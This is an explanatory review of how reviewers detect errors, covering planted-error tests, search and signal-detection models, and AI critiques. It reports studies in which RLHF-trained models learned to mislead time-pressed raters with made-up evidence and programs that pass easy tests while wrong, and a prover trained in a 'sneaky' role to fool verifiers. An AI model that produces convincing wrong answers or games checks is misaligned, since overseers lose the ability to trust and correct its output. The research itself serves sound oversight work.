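# Time limits, answer length and AI critiques in expert error detection

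## How planted-error tests measure a reviewer

Expert error detection means finding mistakes in something that another person or a machine has produced, such as a bug in a program or a flawed method in a medical paper. Programmers do it when they review a colleague's code before it is used, and scientists do it as peer reviewers. Both miss many errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, that sent 607 peer reviewers three papers with nine major methodological errors in each. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average, and short training courses barely helped.

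How much a reviewer catches may depend on the time available, the length and complexity of the work, and how tired the reviewer is. It may now also depend on whether the reviewer sees a critique written by a language model, an AI system that produces text and code. A critique is a list of claimed problems in an answer, usually tied to quoted passages. A person who sees one before or while judging is doing assisted review.

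### Why raters' mistakes matter for AI

Companies that build language models have their own reason to care about missed errors, because they use human judgements in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those ratings, and then they adjust the first model until its answers score highly with the second. None of these steps measures correctness directly. If raters approve wrong answers that look right, the reward model gives such answers high scores and training produces more of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what developers want (correctness, as expert judges without a time limit would judge it) from what individual raters approve under time pressure, and both from the reward model's imitation of those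 raters. In the paper's experiments, RLHF raised human approval but barely changed correctness.

In the OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expect the problem to grow as models improve, until even seasoned experts can't reliably judge the models' output. Human reviewers' limits also matter after training, when someone has to approve AI-written code for use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) point out in another OpenAI paper, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that the volume of such code quickly exceeds what people can check thoroughly.

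### The test, step by step

To calculate what share of errors a reviewer caught, researchers need to know how many there were. In a planted-error test, they add known errors to sound work, give it to a reviewer who does not know where the errors are, and compare the reviewer's report with their own record.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, took six small programs, each in a Java and a Python version, and had two of the authors and an outside professional developer check them for quality. They then planted 48 issues across the twelve versions, between one and seven in each, following a published taxonomy of what code reviewers find in practice. Some issues made the code untidy, such as duplicated code, and others were bugs, such as converting numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. The researchers left out faults that anyone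 would notice at once, such as a bug that crashes the program. After the developers had reviewed the programs, two authors independently read all 72 reviews and marked which planted issues each one had reported. They disagreed on three reviews and settled those by discussion.

The person who plants the fault can also do the scoring. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues asked paid labellers to write summaries with a deliberately hard-to-spot flaw, along with the critique a good reader should make. The same labellers later judged whether other people had found the flaw. A longer list of complaints proves little, because without a known flaw the researchers could not tell a valid critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one. A known flaw also makes scorers more consistent. McAleese and colleagues had contractors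 insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and raters agreed far more often on whether a critique mentioned a particular recorded bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivia.

Some tests record only a verdict, correct or faulty, and a reviewer can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave twelve AI models code describing hardware circuits to review, then audited the explanation behind every correct "buggy" verdict. Across all models, 94% of these explanations named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B, a weak model that would look passable on verdicts alone, labelled 74% of the faulty modules buggy but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

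The answer key can be wrong too. Supposedly sound work often has flaws that nobody planted, so a complaint outside the list may still be true. Tufano and colleagues therefore counted the extra issues and asked two outside developers to rate severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, and the extra ones that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, which is less serious but not trivial. Mahmud found the opposite problem in six of 120 "buggy" modules, which worked exactly like their correct versions and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before he removed them, those six accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

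### What the scores mean

The *catch rate*, which many papers call recall or hit rate, is the share of known errors that a reviewer reports. A *false alarm* is a reported problem that is not real, and one that an AI critic invents in code is usually called a *hallucinated bug*. A *nitpick* is a true but trivial complaint that still takes the reader's time. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out. *Precision* is the share of reported problems that are real. A *wrong approval* is a reviewer's acceptance of a faulty answer.

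Some papers call a wrong approval a "false positive". Wen and colleagues do, because they count a judgement that the answer is correct as the positive outcome. In most work on bug-finding, the positive outcome is a reported bug, so a false positive is a false alarm, the opposite mistake.

A catch rate means little without a count of false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. GPT-4.1, one of the models that Mahmud tested, missed under 2% of the faulty modules but rejected 59% of the sound ones. Many planted-error tests can't detect this kind of failure because they include only faulty items, so they measure how much reviewers miss but not how often reviewers would reject sound work.

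Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers, 20 of which are faulty. Working alone, the reviewer flags 10 of the 20 faulty answers and 4 of the 80 sound ones. With an AI critique, the same reviewer flags 15 faulty answers and 12 sound ones. Assume that each flag counts as one reported problem and that each flag on a faulty answer names the real fault. With the critique, the catch rate rises from 50% to 75% and wrong approvals fall from 10 to 5, but precision drops from 71% (10 of 14 flags) to 56% (15 of 27).

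In this case, the reviewer's rates are unchanged, but only 20 of 1,000 answers (2%) are faulty.

| Invented example | Alone, 20 faulty in 100 | With critique, 20 faulty in 100 | Alone, 20 faulty in 1,000 | With critique, 20 faulty in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Sound answers flagged | 4 of 80 | 12 of 80 | 49 of 980 | 147 of 980 |
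| Wrong approvals | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Precision | 71% | 56% | 17% | 9% |

The assisted reviewer is exactly as good as before, and yet about ten of every eleven flags are now false. In symbols, if *p* is the share of answers that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound answers that the reviewer flags, then

precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so the critique adds more false alarms for each extra catch. Five extra catches come with 8 extra false alarms in the first setting and 98 in the second.

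Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on what the flags are for. Trębacz and colleagues define the value of a reported bug as the chance that it is real times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is false times the damage a false alarm does. With the invented figures, at 56% precision a real catch has to save at least 1.8 times the cost of a check plus 0.8 times the damage of a false alarm. At 9% precision the multiples are 10.8 and 9.8. For a tool that working programmers see, OpenAI's team gave up some catch rate for higher precision, reasoning that people bypass noisy tools. They tolerated over-sensitive automated checks during training. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know the right balance for human raters who use critiques in an RLHF pipeline.

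The example holds the reviewer's rates fixed as faults become rare, but real reviewers' rates may change. Psychologists have studied this mostly with pictures. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold, and trained radiologists and security officers are also affected. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* gives the usual explanation, which is that people become more reluctant to report anything when targets are rare, so hits and false alarms both fall. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment with people who label images, likewise found that misses fell and false alarms rose as positive cases became more common. But according to *Effects of prevalence and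 feedback in the identification of blast cells*, rarity sometimes makes observers more willing to report a target, and whether they get feedback after each answer can determine the direction of the shift.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets make up well below 1% of real cases in cancer screening and airport checks. Planted-error tests usually put a fault in half of the items or in all of them. If rarity makes errors in code and text easier to miss, as it does with targets in X-ray images, such tests overstate what reviewers catch in ordinary work where errors are rare. It is plausible but far from established that code and text resemble X-ray images in this way.

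### Planted and natural errors

A natural error is a mistake that the author, human or AI, made without being asked to. Researchers usually know of a natural error because somebody noticed it, which makes it one of the easier ones to find. McAleese and colleagues say this of their own set of natural errors, which consists of bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's code. Catch rates on these errors will therefore tend to be too high. Trębacz and colleagues add that a test built from known issues cannot credit a reviewer who finds a new one.

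A test suite or simulator can expose natural errors in code that no reader has spotted, and Mahmud confirmed the faults in his study this way. No equivalent tool exists for prose, and even in code, natural errors are hard to collect in large numbers. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs that contain both human and AI errors, uses planted AI errors because gathering natural ones at scale was infeasible, although natural ones would have been more realistic.

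Tests with planted errors can overstate or understate how well a reviewer finds natural ones, depending on who planted the errors and how. On 42 hardware designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, the twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. The planted bugs came from small mechanical edits, such as a swapped operator, while the natural ones were in code that a model had generated to look right. At OpenAI, by contrast, contractors had instructions to plant bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss, and these bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural ones in the comparison. The natural bugs came from the set with the easy errors, so part of this gap comes from selection.

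In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in a programming course as they repaired AI-written code. When the first faulty program a student saw had a planted bug, the student's next step solved the problem 90% of the time, compared with 51% for a natural bug. The typical repair was also smaller, with a median of 4 changed characters compared with 24. However, the two groups of bugs arose in different situations. The system planted a bug only after the AI had produced a correct program, whereas the natural failures often resulted from a student's unclear request. The researchers decline to interpret the gap as a difference in difficulty.

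Planted bugs can pass for real ones, but this does not show that reviewers would catch both kinds equally often. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience tried to tell real bugs from planted ones and were right 55% of the time, little better than chance. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise found no evidence that experts could reliably tell the two apart. These results rule out obvious signs that a bug was planted. But the judges in *SWE-Synth* were shown each bug and its fix, so the test did not measure how easily reviewers would find either kind.

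Omissions need separate treatment because a missing fact leaves no wrong sentence for a reviewer to point to. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. A researcher can plant one by deleting a fact. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites one such study, by Biro and colleagues. Physicians in that study reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the outright errors.

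For these reasons, an absolute catch rate on planted errors is a weak guide to how a reviewer performs in ordinary work. Comparing catch rates with and without a critique in the same study is more reliable, because the planted errors are the same in both conditions. The comparison can still be biased if the critic model was trained on planted errors. OpenAI's CriticGPT was trained this way, and McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones.

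### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers very different people in these studies. Wen and colleagues use "expert human subjects" for 35 people from the freelance site Upwork, who mostly described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and for ten college students with Python experience who judged programs. Saunders and colleagues used hourly contractors whose stated qualification was fluent English. The OpenAI contractors who reviewed code for CriticGPT reported a median of five years with Python. The 29 participants in Tufano and colleagues' study averaged 11.4 years of programming, ranging from 3 to 35, and all but one were working as professional developers at the time. The *BMJ* reviewers and Biro's physicians were practitioners judging work in their own field.

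Comparing these groups' catch rates can't isolate the value of experience, because too much else differs. Wen's evaluators had three minutes for a question about a long passage or ten for a program, while OpenAI's contractors spent a median of about fifty minutes on a piece of code. The *BMJ* reviewers found roughly three in ten of the major errors and the physicians a similar share, but the reviewers were reading research papers and the physicians short messages, and different people had chosen the errors by different rules. Years of experience are also a poor measure of how well someone knows the material under review. McAleese and colleagues saw that some of their contractors were competent in Python but didn't know the libraries the code used. They think people who would outperform the models they tested could surely be found, and they present their human figures as typical of the contractors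 who rate ChatGPT's answers, not as the best that people can do.

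## Models of how time, length and workload limit detection

Few experiments vary only review time, so much of the reasoning about deadlines and workloads relies on formal models. The oldest come from search theory, which the mathematician B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

### Random search

The simplest model treats an error as an object lying somewhere in the work, and the reviewer as a searcher who passes over it in no particular order. If the reviewer spends *t* minutes on *L* lines and effectively searches *c* lines a minute, then

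catch probability = 1 − exp(−*ct*/*L*).

Here *c* is a speed, not the catch rate as in the earlier formula for precision. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the formula by dividing the searcher's path into many short pieces. Each piece sweeps a small share of the area, and the chance of missing the object on that piece is one minus that share. The product of these chances is close to exp(−coverage), where coverage is the total area swept divided by the area to search, or *ct*/*L* for a reviewer.

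The derivation assumes that the object stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere, that the pieces of the path fall independently of one another, and that the searcher always detects the object within a certain distance and never beyond it. The guide compares the result with a perfectly systematic search, which covers nothing twice. The results below for both searches use invented values and *c* = 10.

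| Review | Coverage | Random search | Perfectly systematic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes on 300 lines | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 30 minutes on 600 lines | 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 15 minutes on 600 lines | 0.25 | 22% | 25% |

Real searches at sea fall between the two, and the guide argues that they get closer to the random curve as navigation errors, distractions and poor conditions accumulate. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets* uses two similar extremes, search without memory and exhaustive search, to model how people look for a target on a screen.

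In this model only the ratio of time to length matters, so halving the time lowers detection as much as doubling the length. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), which drew on several hundred inspections and later test results, also relates effectiveness to effort per thousand lines. Returns diminish quickly. On 300 lines, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first half hour, another 23 percentage points in the second and about 9 in the third. A reviewer with 30 minutes for 600 lines finds more errors by skimming all 600 (39%) than by reading only 300 (63% of half the errors, or 32%).

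Reviewers also catch more errors in total when the work is longer, which can make a bad review look productive. With one error per 100 lines, a reviewer given 30 minutes finds 1.9 of the 3 errors in the short program and 2.4 of the 6 in the long one.

The same arithmetic applies to adding reviewers. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) give the example of reviewers who work independently and each have a 40% chance of finding a defect. At least one of two reviewers will find it 64% of the time, and at least one of three 78% of the time. In 340 reviews at the telecoms company Lucent, the number of defects found rose less than proportionally with preparation effort. This is consistent with diminishing returns but doesn't show that the curve is exponential, because the researchers expected the relationship to flatten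 and fitted a curve of a different form.

For code and text, the model's weakest assumption is that a reviewer who reaches an error recognises it. Even for searches at sea, the Coast Guard guide separates detecting an object from recognising it as the one the searcher wants. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, found that many of the hard-to-find defects in an inspection experiment were "delocalised", meaning that the information needed to recognise them was spread through the software. Suppose a reviewer has to notice two distant lines and finds each independently. The three percentages for random search then fall to 40%, 15% and 5%, so a tighter deadline reduces detection by a larger proportion. These percentages are still too high, because the reviewer must also connect the two lines.

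An omission has no location to search. *c* is also not really constant, since it may start low while the reviewer works out what the program does and fall again as attention fades over a session. The invented value is also fast compared with the pace in *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*, where Dunsmore and colleagues had students inspect Java at about 100 lines an hour, which is comparable to published industrial rates.

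### When work outgrows the reviewers

The formula covers one piece of work, but a reviewer's time per piece depends on how many others are waiting. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this as a throughput constraint for institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. If *V* outputs arrive in a period, each needs *h* hours of a reviewer's time for a proper review, and the reviewers have *C* hours between them, then proper review of everything is possible only if

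*V* × *h* ≤ *C*.

(Naito writes *L* for the hours per output.) Beyond that point, reviewers skip some outputs or give each one less attention. If a share *p* of outputs contains an error, the reviewers miss *V* × *p* × (1 − catch rate) errors per period, and the institution sees only the errors they catch.

Suppose a team has 20 hours a week to check 40 programs of 300 lines each, and one program in five contains an error. At 30 minutes per program, the random-search formula predicts that the team will find 5 of the 8 errors and miss 3. If the number of programs doubles and the team stays the same size, it will find only one more error, 6 of 16, and miss 10, more than three times as many as before.

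Naito's main result is that if the load (*V* × *h*) grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, load eventually overtakes capacity, however much slack there was at the start. If load grows at 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays that point by 2.6 years. An AI assistant that makes every reviewer twice as fast has the same effect. Slowing the growth in load helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. The result fails if capacity can also compound at least as fast as load.

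Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit work and no mechanical check can show that it is correct. A company that reviews its own programmers' code can control how much they submit and can run tests, so its reviewers need not stay overloaded. He cites research on patent examiners as evidence that time per item matters. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

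The inequality doesn't describe how overloaded people behave. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that they come to over-trust automated output and approve requests by reflex after receiving too many, and that this can happen unnoticed long before any visible failure.

### How much checking is worth the time

Even a reviewer who isn't overloaded has reason to stop before finding everything. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts, a share *p* of which contain an error. If a draft contains an error, the worker's chance of finding it follows the random-search curve, with an average search time of *κ* minutes (*κ* = *L*/*c* in the notation above). An error takes *R* minutes to repair if the worker finds it and *D* minutes to deal with later if not.

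One more minute of checking is worthwhile while the chance that it turns up an error, multiplied by the saving *D* − *R*, exceeds one minute. That chance shrinks as checking goes on, because an error that was there would probably have turned up already. The best checking time is therefore

*κ* × ln(*p*/*p*\*), where *p*\* = *κ*/(*D* − *R*),

and zero if *p* is below the threshold *p*\*.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600 minutes, so the threshold is 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each for about 12 minutes. If 1% do, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate AI therefore saves time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate falls below the threshold, when checking stops. Making errors easier to find improves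 the work because it lowers *κ*.

Length has the opposite effect. If costs are the same, 20% of drafts contain an error and *c* is again 10, the threshold is 5% for 300 lines and 10% for 600, but the best checking time is about 41 minutes for both. The worker therefore lets through twice as many errors in the longer drafts. In practice, a longer draft is more likely to contain an error, which would justify more time. Laitenberger and colleagues found that size had only a limited influence on how long Lucent's reviewers prepared, and suspected fatigue. Reviewers who were weighing costs could produce the same pattern.

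The model assumes that each draft contains at most one error, repairs work, and there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the worker fixes the checking time in advance and takes into account later costs that may fall on somebody else. Some results also depend on the exponential detection curve, and Lijo found that the logarithmic rule failed with two other curves. With any curve, overestimating the AI's reliability never leads a worker to check more or let fewer errors through. With the example's costs, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of measured time per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, if the true rate is above 8.5%.

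Lijo tested parts of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked one-page briefs with nine financial figures, at most one of which was wrong, and each lookup showed it one line of a company's official accounts. Its instructions set the loss at 3 minutes for each lookup and 600 minutes for a missed error. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeded 27/600 = 4.5%.

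When Lijo fixed the number of lookups at 0, 1, 3 or 9, the reviewer caught 0, 32, 48 and 100% of the seeded errors, respectively. The first lookup, which the reviewer targeted better than chance, added 32 percentage points, and later lookups added an average of 8 or 9 points each, up to the ninth. Lijo interprets the results as diminishing returns, and an exponential curve fit them slightly better than a straight line, but the flattening comes entirely from the larger gain at the first lookup. The shape of the curve is uncertain because each level had only 25 faulty drafts.

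When the reviewer could choose how much to check, it almost always made either no lookups or all nine, whereas effort rises gradually in the model. It switched from none to all nine between stated error rates of 2% and 5%, close to the break-even point in its instructions. In another part of the test, 30% of drafts were faulty, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer then checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error, so misplaced trust let errors through by reducing the amount of checking.

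### Sensitivity and readiness to object

People often notice something odd and let it pass. Signal detection theory allows for this. It assumes that every answer arouses some suspicion, and that the reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty answers arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two distributions overlap. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

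*Sensitivity*, written *d*′, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty answers from sound ones. The *criterion* is the threshold, and a low one means a reviewer who objects readily. In the basic version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses for people working with automated aids, both distributions are bell curves of equal width and *d*′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. It follows that

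*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(share of sound answers flagged),

where *z* turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve.

Working alone, the hypothetical reviewer in the earlier example caught 50% of faulty answers and flagged 5% of sound ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.64. With a critique, the reviewer caught 75% and flagged 15%, for a *d*′ of 1.71. The critique barely improved the reviewer's ability to tell good answers from bad. Nearly all the extra catches came from a greater readiness to object, which the reviewer could have adopted without any AI.

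Real experts can be reluctant to object too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct assessments, so *d*′ was about 1.1. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, with a neutral threshold they would have caught 71% of the errors and flagged 29% of the correct assessments. Their doubts also had little effect on their own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

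A catch rate alone can't separate sensitivity from threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models as overseers, offers two rival predictions about answers that include a long record of the steps taken. The record might look so thorough that the overseer has more trouble telling errors from correct work, which would lower sensitivity. Or the overseer might find more claims to doubt and reject more answers, both correct and incorrect. Overall accuracy can also hide a shift in threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI aids that recommend an answer with aids built around hypotheses, and argues that people can perform equally well with both while requiring different amounts of evidence. The hypothesis-based aids left people's thresholds close to where they were without AI.

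### Why rare errors slip through

Signal detection theory gives one reason why reviewers might miss more errors when errors are rare, as people do with rare targets in pictures. If only 1% of answers are faulty, the odds before reading are 99 to 1 that an answer is sound, so a reviewer needs evidence 99 times stronger to justify an objection than if half were faulty. For a reviewer with a *d*′ of 3 who wants to make as few mistakes of either kind as possible, the best threshold rises so far that misses go from 7% to 51% of faulty answers, even though the reviewer's ability and effort are unchanged.

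*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that, for the same fall in prevalence, Wolfe and colleagues measured a smaller rise in the miss rate in visual search, from 7% to 30%. But the calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best threshold doesn't move, so every extra miss is a real loss.

Reviewers may also search less carefully when errors are rare. In Lijo's model, the best checking time shrinks as errors become rarer and reaches zero at the threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed misses of the rarer targets mainly to drifting attention.

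Attempts to stop searchers missing rare targets offer some evidence about why they miss them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback increased detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. Slower responses did not help, which counts against the idea that people simply stop searching too soon. The successful remedy seems to have lowered the threshold for reporting a target.

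### When a critique pays

An AI critique can save the reviewer some search time, but every false claim in it takes time to refute. The random-search formula can express both effects in minutes. Suppose the critique finds a share *s* of the errors and makes *F* false claims, each of which takes *r* minutes to refute. Assume too that the reviewer recognises every true claim, and that the AI and the reviewer miss errors independently of each other.

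After reading the critique, the reviewer has a share 1 − *s* of the errors left to find. Getting that far alone would have taken (*L*/*c*) × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) minutes, so that is the time saved, provided that the reviewer would have searched at least that long. The critique pays when

(*L*/*c*) × ln(1/(1 − *s*)) > *F* × *r*.

Time spent confirming true claims doesn't appear, because a reviewer who finds an error alone has to confirm it as well.

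With *c* = 10, a critique that finds half of the errors saves about 21 minutes on 300 lines. If refuting a false claim takes 5 minutes, the reviewer can refute four and still save time. On 600 lines the critique saves 42 minutes, enough to refute eight. On 50 lines it saves under 4 minutes, less than it takes to refute one. Critiques therefore help most on long work, as long as the number of false claims doesn't grow with length too.

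The same condition applies if the reviewer has a fixed time and wants to catch as many errors as possible. Without help, a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on 300 lines catches 63% of the errors. If the reviewer has a critique with two false claims, 20 minutes remain for searching and the reviewer catches 74%. If the critique has six false claims, no time remains and the reviewer catches only the 50% that the AI found.

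Precision is a poor guide to *F*. *CR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, counts a comment towards precision only if it identifies the known bug, so other valid suggestions lower the score just as noise does. Its signal-to-noise ratio, the number of bug hits and valid suggestions divided by the number of noisy comments, comes closer to what the condition requires. For example, a critique with six useful comments and a ratio of 3 contains two noisy ones. But nitpicks also take time, and some may count as valid suggestions.

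The assumption of independence probably overstates the value of critiques more than any other assumption does. If the AI mainly finds errors that the reviewer would have spotted in the first few minutes, it saves only those few minutes, not 21. The condition also assumes that the reviewer refutes every false claim. If the reviewer accepts one and passes on a false alarm, the right-hand side must also include the resulting harm.

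## Experiments in which reviewers judge against the clock

If the random-search formula is roughly right, reviewers with less time should miss more errors. Many experiments with a time limit give every reviewer the same limit and vary only the answers, so they don't test this prediction. They do measure how often reviewers approve wrong answers when time is short, and how much that depends on the way an answer is written.

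### Answers that win approval without being right

Wen and colleagues asked whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They collected answers from the same models before and after RLHF and had people judge both sets without knowing which was which.

On the reading task, evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The passages came from the reading-comprehension dataset *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). For each question, the model picked one of two options and argued for it. On the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a Python program for an algorithmic problem. A program was correct if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average. Evaluators could write their own tests and run the program, but the researchers disabled copying to stop them from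 pasting the code into ChatGPT.

The evaluators earned more for correct judgements. On the reading task, they received $3 for a right judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. On programs, pay ranged from $1 for a wrong judgement made with full confidence to $9 for a right one. The researchers first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, gave each ten practice items, and kept 35 readers and 10 programmers. They dropped readers who simply agreed with the model, and programmers who cheated or tested carelessly.

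For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built on human judgements of this kind of answer, and another with a reward model built on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

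| Before and after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong approvals, as a share of faulty answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On these questions, wrong approvals rose by 24.1 points on reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programs. In the worst case, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

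Reviewers got worse at judging the answers produced after RLHF even though they tried no less hard. Readers used the full three minutes for both sets of answers. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes on these programs, although with so few people the result was only just statistically significant.

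Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began with a case for option A and ended with a case for option B. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because its made-up statistics seemed conclusive.

Faulty programs produced before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those produced after RLHF could pass all three to five. In one pair of faulty programs, the later one passed every test the evaluator tried, even though it passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which pushed evaluators to rely on tests instead of reading the code. They also contained fewer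 of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Some of the rise in wrong approvals follows directly from the training. The researchers rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, and evaluators then checked the programs with a handful of easy tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead and repeated the human evaluation on 160 questions, wrong approvals rose much less.

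The reading result has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. This training gave the model little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. Chandna et al. repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

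In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original team argues that many developers still cut off long inputs, and that it deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The critics object less strongly to the programming result. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

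Nobody in this dispute repeated the human tests, and the evaluators' error rates stand. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces answers like these. The models are also long out of date. Both had about 7 billion parameters, and the one used for the reading task was Llama 2, from 2023. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people would wrongly approve a current model's answers.

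### Forty-five seconds for a maths solution

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an OpenAI experiment with a much tighter limit. Contractors had a strict 45 seconds to decide whether a worked solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and the instructions warned them that they might not have time to read everything. The researchers assigned solutions to 75 contractors, excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. Nobody worked for more than four hours in total, to limit practice and fatigue. Unlike Wen's evaluators, the contractors earned the same whether they were right or wrong.

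The researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It got better at mathematics, but its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors judged these solutions less accurately than the starting model's and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

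Coverage falls as solutions get longer if the limit stays at 45 seconds, so the random-search formula may explain part of the decline. But these solutions were also badly written, and the experiment can't separate the effects of length and poor writing.

To make solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models in a game. The smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover, a model with about a thousand times the verifier's computing power, earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so verifiers become harder to fool.

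Although the game involved no human judges, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions over the rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct.

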